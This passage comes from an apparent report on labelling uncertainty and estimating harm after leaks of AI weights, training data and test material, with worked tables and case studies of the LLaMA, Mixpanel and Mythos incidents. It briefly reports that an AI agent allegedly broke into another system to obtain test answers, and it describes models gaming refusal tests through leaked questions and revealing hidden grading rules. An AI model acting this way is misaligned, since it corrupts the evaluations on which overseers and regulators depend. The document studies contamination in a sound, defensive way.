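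Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template on the principle, among others, that reporters should specify whether their inputs are known, estimated or unknown. The template offers those options for the dates when an incident began, was discovered and ended, for the number of people affected and for the economic damage. Its list of "suspected" contributing factors includes an "unknown" box. But the required list of harm types has only tick-boxes: physical, psychological, financial, environmental, discrimination, privacy, reputational and other. A developer that suspects a privacy violation can tick the box or leave it empty, but can't mark the harm as suspected. It can explain this in a nearby text field, but anyone who sorts reports by their boxes won't see the explanation. Even where "unknown" is available, it doesn't separate effects that weren't assessed from those that were assessed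 but couldn't be determined.

In September 2025, the European Commission published a draft reporting form for serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It published a form for general-purpose models with systemic risk on 4 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the Commission's approach, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, reporters give the "likely cause" in an early report and the definitive cause in the final one, so they can record a suspicion about cause. The OECD's 2025 framework has reporters state whether an AI system was a direct cause of the harm or a contributing factor. Both answers describe the system's role, and a reporter could be sure or unsure of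 either.

The harm framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes closer, because it separates harms that have occurred from harms that may yet occur. But it sorts harms by time, and the hardest cases after a leak are often harms that may already have occurred without anyone noticing. These don't fit well in either group.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting flaws in AI systems, after surveying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. Security researchers who tried early versions on real flaws they had found pointed out that "unknown" options were missing, and the designers added them. In the version the paper gives, the opening question still allows only yes or no. It asks whether the flaw has already caused an incident of harm, and the answer helps determine which questions come next. A developer that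 discovered yesterday that its weights had leaked can't answer properly, because "no" would be true only in the sense that the developer hasn't heard of any harm.

A small fix would be to attach the four labels to each type of harm. The reporter could then mark a privacy violation as inferred and physical harm as unassessed, and recipients could sort reports by harm type and label.

### A worked example

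The table below continues the earlier invented case, in which a developer found intruders in a staff account on 3 June. It shows the position on 12 June, with one entry updated on 16 June. High confidence means a direct record covers the whole relevant period. Moderate means the evidence is indirect or has some gaps, and low means most of the relevant records are unreviewed.

| Effect | Label | Evidence | Likelihood | Confidence | Review coverage | Next step and date |
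|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders opened the weights | Confirmed | Storage log for 3 June | Not needed | High | Storage log, 20 May–5 June: all | Keep an image of the log; review closed |
| Intruders copied the weights | Inferred | No large transfer in traffic records for 1–5 June | Unlikely (20–45%) | Low | 5 of 17 days | Review 20–31 May by 19 June |
| Somebody is running a copy of the weights | Undetermined | No copy found on public sites, which says little about private use | No estimate, but no higher than for copying | None given | Main model-sharing sites, on 10 June | Search again on 10 July |
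| Intruders learned the names of the 40 business customers | Inferred | The account's start page lists them, and the intruders signed in | Very likely (80–95%) | Moderate | All sign-in records | Tell the customers by 15 June |
| Intruders read customers' chats | Undetermined | The system keeps no record of reads | No estimate | None given | All existing records | Act as if they did; warn all 40 customers by 15 June |
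| Intruders used a password from a chat to enter a customer's system | 12 June: unassessed. 16 June: confirmed for one customer | 12 June: none. 16 June: that customer's login records | Not needed for that customer; none given for the rest | High for that customer | 12 June: 0 of 40 customers. 16 June: 1 of 40 | Get results from the other 39 by 23 June |
| Intruders copied the benchmark answers | Unassessed | None yet | None given | None given | No logs | Review all logs with the testing institute by 26 June |
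| Somebody used the stolen model to injure a person | Unassessed | None yet | None given | None given | Nothing | Assess what the model could do without its safety measures by 30 June |

The rating of "unlikely" for copying comes from the formula for a search that finds nothing. With a prior probability of 0.30, coverage of 5 days in 17 and a detection probability of 0.9, the result is 24%. The developer has no separate estimate for somebody running a copy, but that probability can be no higher than 24%, because nobody can run a copy without obtaining one. The same check works on any chain of effects. If a later step is estimated to be more likely than the one it depends on, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

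The unassessed rows have no likelihood because any number there would come from what the analyst expected before the review began. Their likelihood cells contain the words "none given" because some readers would take an empty cell for a zero.

The password row changed because the developer's warning led one customer to search its login records. The customer found an entry from the network address that the intruders had used on 3 June. They had signed in with a password that the customer had created for a test and typed into one chat and nowhere else. This confirms the effect for that customer. It also moves the reading of that customer's chat, which the developer's own records could not settle, from undetermined to inferred and almost certain (95–99%), since the intruders could hardly have got the password any other way. Evidence held by someone else can therefore sometimes settle an undetermined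 effect. For the other 39 customers, whether the intruders read the chats stays undetermined, but they now have more reason to change their passwords without waiting for proof.

### How the labels can mislead

The 24% for copying looks more exact in the table than it is, because it depends on the prior, like any result from a fruitless search. Priors of 0.10 and 0.60 would change the entry to "very unlikely" (8%) and "roughly even chance" (52%). The developer could print the prior, or write that the answer lies between those two terms and will stay there until someone reviews the May records. The range is less satisfying to read, but it more fairly describes what the developer knows.

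Using fewer probability bands might also help. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst argues that the seven-point scale makes overly fine distinctions, and proposes four categories. The analyst reports writing or editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the official scale. This is one person's experience, but the argument seems right for leaks. The band for "roughly even chance" is only ten percentage points wide, and a company with half its logs unread can rarely defend a claim that narrow.

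Readers also introduce errors when they interpret words for likelihood. Sherman Kent, who helped found US intelligence analysis, gave the classic example in a 1964 article. His colleagues had agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility" in an official 1951 estimate. When Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

A printed key helps less with this than one might expect. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people online. Some participants saw the percentages in brackets beside each term, some could click through to the full table, some could hover over a term to see its range, and some got no guide. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. With them, interpretations matched the official range 66% of the time on average, against 32% with no guide. A report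 should therefore print the range every time it uses a term, as the table above does, and expect many readers to misinterpret the term anyway.

The label "inferred" can make a guess look better supported than it is. Suppose the developer had written that the intruders were probably after money and so were unlikely to have taken the weights. That reasoning relies on an assumption about what thieves want and offers no evidence about the weights. ODNI requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name the signs that would change their judgements.

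An inferred row should go back to "unassessed" if its evidence cell doesn't name a record, a file or an observation. The row on copied weights passes this test, but it assumes that the traffic records for June are complete. If the intruders deleted some of them, the search is much weaker evidence and the estimate moves back towards the prior of 30%. The row on customers' names makes a safer assumption, that the intruders looked at the page in front of them.

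A second analyst can catch guesses that the first has stopped noticing. The second analyst should get the evidence and the coverage figures but not the first analyst's labels, and should label the rows alone before the two compare. Some disagreement is normal. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. With only eight rows, the percentage of matching labels means little, and the purpose of the comparison is to find the rows where the labels differ. In the invented case, a second analyst might well disagree with the label "undetermined" for somebody running a copy of the weights, and argue that the ceiling from the row above is enough to call it "inferred, unlikely".

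The second analyst should preferably come from outside the company, since two employees have the same reasons to hope for a mild result. If the two analysts still disagree after discussion, the report should print both labels with the reasons for each. ODNI asks for similar disclosure when intelligence agencies differ significantly in their judgements, so that people relying on the analysis know about the dispute.

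## Estimating the harm from leaked weights, training data and evaluation material

The four labels don't specify how much harm an effect did or how much of that harm would have happened anyway. To estimate the harm a leak caused, a developer has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the leak. If a thief uses stolen weights to write scam emails that a free model would have written just as well, the victims' losses are real, but the leak contributed almost nothing to them.

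Researchers who study open-weight models use the term marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as how much a model's release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same comparison works for leaked weights and, with some changes, for leaked data and tests.

### Weights

The estimate starts with what the model can do without its safeguards, because a determined thief will remove them. Tests of the public product understate this. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions many open-weight models that people have tuned for harmful tasks. Safeguards still prevent some harm if the weights reach the general public, since many casual users lack the skill or patience to remove them. Restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data is harder than removing safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite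 research in which such filtering was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences that developers add afterwards.

The developer then needs to know what people can already do with other models. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it compared them with closed models and with three that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and leading open models did about as well. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological risks. That conclusion is fair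 because equal scores on one test don't establish that two models are equally dangerous.

Most developers will not have compared their model with existing tools before a leak happens. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically.

How much a leak adds also depends on who has the copy. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to work this out group by group. The paper is about deliberate releases, but the arithmetic carries over to leaks. Each group would eventually find an adequate substitute for the model by another route, such as a rival's release or its own research. Let *q* be how much the model adds to a group's abilities, and λ the rate per year at which such groups find substitutes. After *t* years, the amount that the group owes to the release is, on average,

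q × e^(−λt)

The second factor is the chance that the group would still have no substitute by then. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for well-funded adversaries, 0.70 for defenders such as software maintainers, and roughly zero for casual misusers.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | No substitute after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded adversaries | 1.05 years | 62% | 39% | 15% |
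| Defenders | 1.43 years | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Casual misusers | Very long | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |

A leak mostly saves a well-funded adversary time. Casual misusers have more to gain, but only if the weights reach them, and they won't if a spy agency keeps its copy to itself. Commey counts defenders' gains as a benefit of open release, but defenders gain nothing when a thief keeps the weights private. An argument that releasing a model would be acceptable therefore doesn't show that its theft was harmless.

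The smooth decline in the table is somewhat artificial because Commey assumes that groups find substitutes independently. In practice, a single open release gives everyone a substitute on the same day. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models consistently 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A thief who takes a leading model on the day its developer finishes it therefore has 6 to 12 months before anyone can download an equal. If the model is already eight months old, the thief has at most four months, and possibly none. These lags come from general benchmarks, but a substitute has to match the particular ability that matters. For example, Commey notes that a model may match the stolen one at finding software flaws but not at carrying out an intrusion.

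The invented developer in the earlier tables has an eight-month-old model that, without safeguards, does no better than the best open models except at finding software flaws. The harm attributable to a leak might then be whatever someone with a copy could do with better flaw-finding over about the next four months. The developer should report this harm separately from the 24% chance that anyone copied the weights. If it multiplied the two into a single score, readers couldn't tell whether a low score meant that copying was unlikely or that the model could do little harm.

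One weakness of the method is that each leak in a series can look minor compared with the one before. Bengio and colleagues make this point about successive releases, whose small added risks can add up to a large total.

### The LLaMA leak

The leak of Meta's LLaMA is a good test of the method because more than three years of consequences are now on record. In early March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the model with approved researchers, someone posted a link to it on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called it the most powerful language model then available to the public. In benchmark tests it matched or beat much larger models that companies did not offer for download. The leak added a lot to what people could download that month.

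Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement printed in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. It did not mention any actual or possible harm. Meta also seems to have asked websites to remove copies as copyright infringements, and it said it would continue its open research (Fortune, 2023). Under the four labels, publication was confirmed, and Meta left every later effect unassessed, at least in public.

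On 6 June, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nine questions to answer by 15 June (US Senate, 2023). They asked what assessment Meta had made, before the release, of the chance and consequences of the model spreading beyond approved users. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether the training data included posts or other content from Meta's customers. Finally, they asked what Meta had done since to limit the damage and to track "the distribution, repurposing, and end use of LLaMA", including in fraud against users of Meta's platforms. These are most of the questions that a harm report should answer unprompted. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, except to reaffirm Meta's commitment to open science.

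Three months after the leak, the senators cited only two examples of misuse or other problems. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford University had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA, after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The senators wrote in their letter that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen".

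Alpaca is weak evidence of harm from the leak. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for under $600. They observed the terms of Meta's research licence and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights, so they probably had the model with permission. If so, Alpaca would have existed without the leak. They closed their demonstration, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The project is better evidence of what people can make from a copy of a model. In a blind comparison by its student authors, the retrained model won 90 times and a commercial OpenAI model won 89 times. An estimate that considers only the leaked model in its original form will miss what retraining can add.

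The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* records more serious allegations, reported by The Washington Post, that people were using LLaMA for sexually explicit chatbots that acted out violent fantasies. The leak is a plausible source of the model for any chatbot makers who were not approved researchers, but the record calls LLaMA "open-source" and doesn't identify where they got their copy.

Tracing copies became much harder in July 2023, when Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download. One example is ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, described in a June 2024 paper. SiliconANGLE (2024) says they built it on the 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's first release, the generation that leaked. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) says they used the 13-billion-parameter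 version of Llama 2, in which case they did not use the leaked weights.

The comparison with a world without the leak gives nearly the same answer whichever account is right. By June 2024, the researchers had been able to download Llama 2 for almost a year, so even if they built ChatBIT on leaked weights, the leak gave them at most a head start. Meta made a broader version of this argument, calling the role of a "single, and outdated" model irrelevant given China's own spending on AI. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, also doubted the impact and noted that it was unclear whether anybody was using ChatBIT. The argument is sound here, but any company would like to make it about its own leak, so readers should expect to see the comparison behind it.

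Meta's open releases, rather than the leak, were mainly responsible for a later wave of uncensored companion chatbots. One person who spoke to Fortune credited Llama's open release with starting a "gold-rush". The leak could still share responsibility for some of the harm from later models if it made Meta more willing to release them openly. But Meta favoured openness before the leak, and nobody outside the company can say what it would have done without the leak.

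### Training data

Leaked training data can harm the people whose information it contains, cause the developer to lose trade secrets, and help its rivals. Each of these harms requires different evidence, and the developer will usually find harm to people the easiest to confirm.

**People in the data.** The leaked file shows what someone could learn about a person. Harm to that person is harder to prove, because a fraudster who has their email address could have got it from an earlier breach. The best evidence is a detail that existed nowhere else, like the test password in the invented case. A developer can prepare for this by planting records of fictional people, each with a unique email address. If a scam arrives at one of those addresses, someone has used the data. The harm also depends on how much the leak adds to what was already public. A name and work address add little, but a year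 of private conversations with a chatbot adds a great deal.

The senators' question about customer data raises a further problem, because a leak of weights can also expose training data. Some models can reproduce long passages of their training text word for word, as the contamination research below shows. A developer whose weights leak should therefore check what personal data the model was trained on.

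**Trade secrets.** Once a copy is confirmed, the document is no longer secret, but the secret's value can still only be estimated. For instance, the labelling instructions that Mercor may have lost could be worth more than the data produced with them. Taori and colleagues reasoned that releasing Alpaca's data, code and weights would add minimal further risk once they had published its simple recipe.

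**Advantage to rivals.** Investigators need evidence from the rival's side to confirm that a leak helped it. If a rival's model reproduces unpublished passages from the stolen files, the rival almost certainly trained on them, or on text that somebody else had copied from them. But a rival that only read the files and borrowed a method leaves no such trace. An improvement in its next model is weak evidence, because other developers' models may improve too. US intelligence agencies faced the same problem in 1999, when they tried to determine how much China had gained from stolen nuclear secrets and how much its own scientists had achieved. In most cases the accurate label will be "inferred", with low confidence, or "undetermined".

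### How leaked tests inflate scores

Developers gather training text in bulk, so a model can learn the answers to a leaked test without anyone at the company intending it. It can then reproduce answers that it might not have been able to work out. Researchers call this benchmark contamination.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for leaked test questions in four public base models, which have had only their initial training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Base models tend to continue in the same format and make up further questions. Some of these models instead reproduced other questions from the real test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the input. The researchers did this for 20 benchmarks and counted an item only if the complete question,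 any answer options and the answer all matched. They then recalculated each model's average score with every reproduced item marked wrong.

| Model | HumanEval (coding) reproduced | OpenBookQA (science) reproduced | Average score | Average with reproduced items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
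| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, drops from first place to last. The contamination is hard to dispute, but the last place is less certain, because the adjustment cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66. A capable model could surely have solved more than 4% of those tasks without having seen them, so ERNIE's real ability probably lies between its original and adjusted averages. A model with a zero in the table may still be contaminated, since it can have learned an answer without reciting it in this experiment. The method can also raise false alarms. All four models "reproduced" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ by one word, because a model that sees one sentence can easily guess the other.

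Two of the models copied a spelling mistake, "examble", from a HumanEval problem. Test designers can create the same kind of evidence deliberately by putting a marker string, a run of characters that appears nowhere else, in the test file. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on a copy of the file. A designer who gives each recipient a different string can also find out whose copy leaked. But a thief can delete the marker, so a model that doesn't reproduce it may still have trained on the leaked file.

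Another approach is to compare a model's results on the old questions with its results on reworded or newly written ones. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the old questions should do worse on the new ones. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this on 74 versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained under known conditions. In the standard condition, models trained on the leaked test had an average advantage of 18.7 percentage points on the original wording. Models trained only on the legitimate material showed no such advantage.

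Their results also show how the comparison can go wrong. On one benchmark, the rewording made the questions harder for all models, and clean models scored about 21 points lower on the new wording. An investigator without a clean model for reference would have wrongly concluded that they had all trained on the original questions. The researchers did not detect models trained on the reworded questions until they compared the models' answers with results on new questions.

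Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 public models and found that contamination hardly affected their order. Rankings on the old and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This seems to conflict with ERNIE's fall. The difference may be partly due to the age of the 47 models, which come from now-outdated generations such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. The two studies also adjust scores differently. More importantly, a leak changes rankings only when some models have learned much more of the test than others. If every developer trains on the same public web pages, all the scores rise together. If only one developer buys a stolen private test, its models gain an advantage over the others, and the ranking can be badly misleading.

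Contamination can make safety tests unreliable even when it distorts every model's score equally, because a regulator checking whether a model meets a standard needs that model's score to be accurate.

Grading rules can leak as well as answers. In a repeat of an earlier study, Qin and colleagues asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro for a harmony in the style of Bach. The task set no vocal ranges, but when they asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be good guesses.

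### Which test results survive a leak

When a safety test's answers leak, the scores of models that were trained and tested before the leak remain as reliable as before. Models trained later may have had the answers in their training data, so their scores are doubtful until fresh questions give a similar result.

A model that finished training before the leak may still find the answers online if it takes the test afterwards with web access. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls such answers "acquired", and so attaches contamination to a particular run and its score instead of to the test as a whole. An AI agent may even break into another system, as OpenAI at first said its models had done to get test answers from Hugging Face. After a leak, somebody has to sort the old scores by when each model's training ended, when it took the test, and whether it had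 web access. A model that was trained further after the leak goes in the doubtful group.

A model's evaluation results are doubtful if it was trained after the earliest date on which the answers could have leaked, which may be well before anyone noticed the leak. The developer in this invented example still has unreviewed records from 20 May onwards, so for now this applies to any model trained after 20 May.

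Contamination can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on the test. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, training on the leaked questions can teach it to refuse only those requests, so it passes when it should fail. On a test of dangerous knowledge, training on leaked answers raises the score and makes the model look more dangerous than its general ability warrants. The second error is less alarming for a regulator, although a model that has memorised hazardous answers may have become somewhat more dangerous.

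Replacing the stolen questions repairs only part of the damage. Angulo and colleagues describe five routes by which answers can reach a model, and keeping a test private blocks only one, the direct use of its questions in training. A model may also have trained on the documents from which the designers wrote the questions, or on later reports of how a predicted event turned out. It may know the pattern of the questions well enough to answer them without real skill, or it may find the answers during the test. New questions on the old template are therefore poor protection against a developer who has studied the stolen ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that when answers spread gradually through the web, the hardest questions tend to stay useful longest because fewer people copy them. They lose this advantage if a thief takes the whole file.

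Few published scores include enough information to be sorted this way. Angulo and colleagues had independent coders examine 41 documents (evaluation papers and releases by organisations), and none of the documents addressed all five routes. Their reporting form allows "unknown" as an entry, which is often the correct entry after a leak.

### Whether to publish an estimate

There is a reasonable case that these estimates are too speculative to publish. The inputs are partly guesses, and the output can depend heavily on them. Commey ran the release model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found that keeping an AI model under the company's control was the best policy in 7.7% of cases with a narrow range of assumptions and 32.3% with a wide one. An analyst could get either result without making a mistake. A thief may also learn from a published estimate which of the model's abilities are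 worth exploiting, and journalists may repeat its headline number for years after the assumptions are out of date.

People read silence about harm as a finding of no harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against a similar mistake about open-weight models, where the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". The mistake is even easier to make with stolen weights, because outsiders can't see private use. When Meta said nothing about harm in March 2023, commentators and senators still made their own estimates, with less information than Meta had.

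The case for publishing is stronger, provided that the developer publishes the parts of the estimate without a total. It can say which open models it used for comparison, who might hold the copy, how many months of advantage the copy gives and which of these inputs are guesses. Anyone who disagrees with an input can then substitute their own. The developer can give the details of a dangerous ability to a regulator in confidence, as long as it discloses the omission in the public version. If it has not yet compared its model with any others, it should say that it has not estimated the harm and give a date by which it will, because readers could take silence to mean that there was none.

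## Wording the first public statement

A developer usually has to make a public statement about a leak long before it can estimate the harm. This first statement may be only a few sentences long, and journalists keep quoting it after the facts have changed. Many such statements are accurate but leave readers unable to tell whether the leak affects them.

### What to include

Six items cover what most readers need:

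1. What happened and when, with separate dates for the start of the intrusion, its discovery and the end of the access.
2. The confirmed effects, each with its evidence.
3. The inferred effects, each with the reasoning and a likelihood.
4. What nobody has examined yet, by system and date, and separately any question that investigators examined without reaching an answer.
5. What readers should do, and what they needn't bother to do.
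6. The date of the next update.

The notice that OpenAI published after an attacker stole user data from its analytics supplier, OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), does well on advice to readers. OpenAI warned that scammers could use the stolen names and email addresses to write convincing messages, and listed things it never asks for by email, such as passwords. It also told users that they did not need to reset their passwords or keys, because the theft had not affected any. That spared a lot of people a pointless chore. (OpenAI was less careful with the address of its own developer site, which it got wrong in one answer of a notice that told readers to check for official OpenAI domains.)

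The notice is weaker on dates. OpenAI said that Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November 2025, but did not say when the attacker got in or copied the data. A user who had received a suspicious email on 5 November could not tell whether the theft might explain it.

OpenAI also did not give a date for an update. It promised to inform people "if we identify new information that materially affects impacted users". After a month of silence, people would not know whether the investigation had finished and found nothing or was still going on. A fixed date removes that ambiguity, even if the company has nothing new to report by then.

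Sometimes a company has to make its first statement in reply to a reporter, with no time to cover all six items. Anthropic had to do this on 21 April 2026, when Bloomberg revealed the Discord group's access to Mythos. Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The statement covered only part of the first item, so readers had to rely on Bloomberg for when the access began, how the group got it and what the group had done with the model.

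Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration, so the claim was better supported than "a report claiming" suggests. Anthropic may have known little more that day, but it could still have said which of Bloomberg's details it had checked, whether it had cut off the access, and when it expected to know more.

### Four common phrases

**"No evidence"**, like "no indication", means that a search found nothing. Readers can conclude little from it unless they also know how much the review covered, as the earlier calculation for fruitless searches showed.

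Anthropic's response on Mythos is an example. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) paraphrases the company as finding no indication that the activity had extended beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Both could be true if the vendor's environment also gave access to those models. In that case, the assurance that the activity stayed there would be much less comforting than it sounds.

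Anthropic might also have missed any further activity. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that the group had used the model continuously since its release earlier that month and still had access. The group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape notice. Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests, though it does not prove, that the company learned of the access from journalists. If so, its monitoring had missed repeated use of its most restricted model, and the lack of warning signs from that monitoring is weak evidence that nothing else happened.

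A company that says it has found no further unauthorised access should also say what it has searched and what it has not. In an invented example, it might write, "We have reviewed the vendor's sign-in records for 7 to 21 April and found no other unauthorised accounts. We have not yet reviewed its records for other models." If the company has not searched anything yet, it should leave the claim out.

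OpenAI also did not describe what it had searched when it reported "no evidence" of effects outside Mixpanel's environment. It said much more firmly that the incident had not exposed any chats, passwords or payment details. It could check the stolen dataset for these, but relied on Mixpanel to have handed over everything. "The file that Mixpanel gave us contains no chats or passwords" would have been just as reassuring and easier to defend.

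**"Limited number"** can describe any number short of everyone. In its Mixpanel notice, OpenAI used "limited" for the analytics data, the customer information and the ChatGPT users involved, but gave no figure for any of them.

OpenAI also had to correct its description of who was affected. The original notice referred only to users of the API, the service through which programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. On 19 December, 23 days later, OpenAI added that the theft also affected ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or signed in to the developer site. It said that it had notified everyone affected in its original outreach, and that nothing else in its understanding had changed.

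The people affected were therefore better informed than the public, but the mismatch between the email and the public notice could have confused them too. A ChatGPT user who didn't use the API might have received OpenAI's email in November and checked it against the notice. Because the notice concerned API users and warned of fake messages from OpenAI, that person could easily have concluded that the genuine email was a scam.

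A count of the people affected is clearer than a vague phrase, as is a range or upper limit if the count isn't finished. A percentage is less helpful on its own, because 0.05 per cent could be five people or fifty thousand, depending on how many users the company has. Defining the group by something its members did, such as signing in to a particular site between two dates, also helps readers work out whether they might belong to it.

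**"May have"** can mean that the company doesn't know whether something happened, or that it did happen to some people and the reader could be one of them. The warning to Notion that intruders "may have accessed potential customer data" had the first meaning, and "potential" added further doubt. OpenAI used the second meaning. A day after receiving the stolen dataset, it wrote that profile information "may have been included". It could look up any user in the file, so the only thing it didn't know was who would be reading the notice.

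If the company is unsure whether a theft happened, it should give a likelihood with its range and name the evidence that would settle the question. If the theft is certain but readers don't know whether their data was in the stolen file, the company should state plainly that the theft happened and explain how they can find out.

Whether a company can accurately call a leak "not a security breach" depends on what counts as a breach and whose security the company means. OpenAI wrote that the Mixpanel theft "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems". This was useful to anyone deciding whether to change a password, but the theft still exposed email addresses that OpenAI had given to Mixpanel.

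A statement that there was no breach is even less informative when a company leaks its own files. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* describes the leak as exposing proprietary technology and internal plans. If the cause was a packaging error, nobody had to break in, so on a narrow definition there was no breach, even though the code had left Anthropic's control.

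The first statement should separate the cause of the leak from what was exposed. For an accidental release, it should explain the mistake, then say when outsiders could download the files, how many downloads there were if anyone recorded it, and whether the files included customer data or credentials. It should also say what the files don't let people do. For example, source code for a programming tool doesn't let anyone run the model behind it, but many people who read that "Claude's code" has leaked will assume that it does.

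### The Mixpanel notice with the four labels

OpenAI could have written the Mixpanel notice as follows. This version uses only facts that OpenAI made public, including the December correction. Words in capitals stand for details that OpenAI did not publish.

> **What happened.** Mixpanel measures how people use our developer site. On 9 November 2025 it discovered that an attacker had entered part of its systems and, on DATE, copied a file about our users. Mixpanel sent us the file on 25 November. **Confirmed.** The file covers NUMBER people: users of our API, and ChatGPT users who sent a ticket to our help centre or signed in to platform.openai.com. It lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. It does not contain chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. **Inferred.** We believe the attacker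 did not enter our own systems, because we searched SYSTEMS for the period DATES and found no sign of it. **Undetermined.** We are watching for misuse of the data, but somebody could use or sell it without our noticing. **Unassessed.** We are still working with Mixpanel to establish the full scope of the incident. Until we finish, we cannot rule out that the attacker took other data about our users. **What to do.** We will email everyone in the file by DATE. If you have heard nothing by then, you are not in it. Be suspicious of unexpected messages that claim to come from us. You do not need to change your password or API keys. **Next update.** We will publish the next update on DATE, even if we have nothing new to report.

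This version is much shorter than the original, partly because it omits the paragraphs about OpenAI's commitment to trust and transparency. Readers can also see where the gaps are. OpenAI must have known how many people were in the file once it had notified them all, and it knew which of its own systems it had searched. It may not have known when the attacker copied the file. If so, it should have written that Mixpanel had not yet established the date.

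A company is more likely to resist the "undetermined" entry than any other, but that entry gives people a reason to stay wary of scams after the company closes its investigation.

### OpenAI's silence in 2023

If no law requires a public statement, a company can avoid these wording problems by not making one. OpenAI did this after a hacker got into its internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. Cade Metz of The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

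According to Metz's sources, the executives decided not to announce the theft because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They did not consider the theft a national security threat because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

The news worried some employees because a foreign state might be able to steal the same kind of secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said it was for leaking information, and he called the dismissal political. The company replied that he did not leave because of his security concerns. It also disputed his description of its security, including this incident, which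 it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

The point about customers is a fair reason not to send them a warning, because none of them had a password to change, but it is a weaker reason for public silence. Stolen design details can help a rival or a government. The executives discounted this mainly because they believed the hacker was a private individual, but a private individual can sell what he steals. Their belief was also an inference. It may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could examine the evidence for it.

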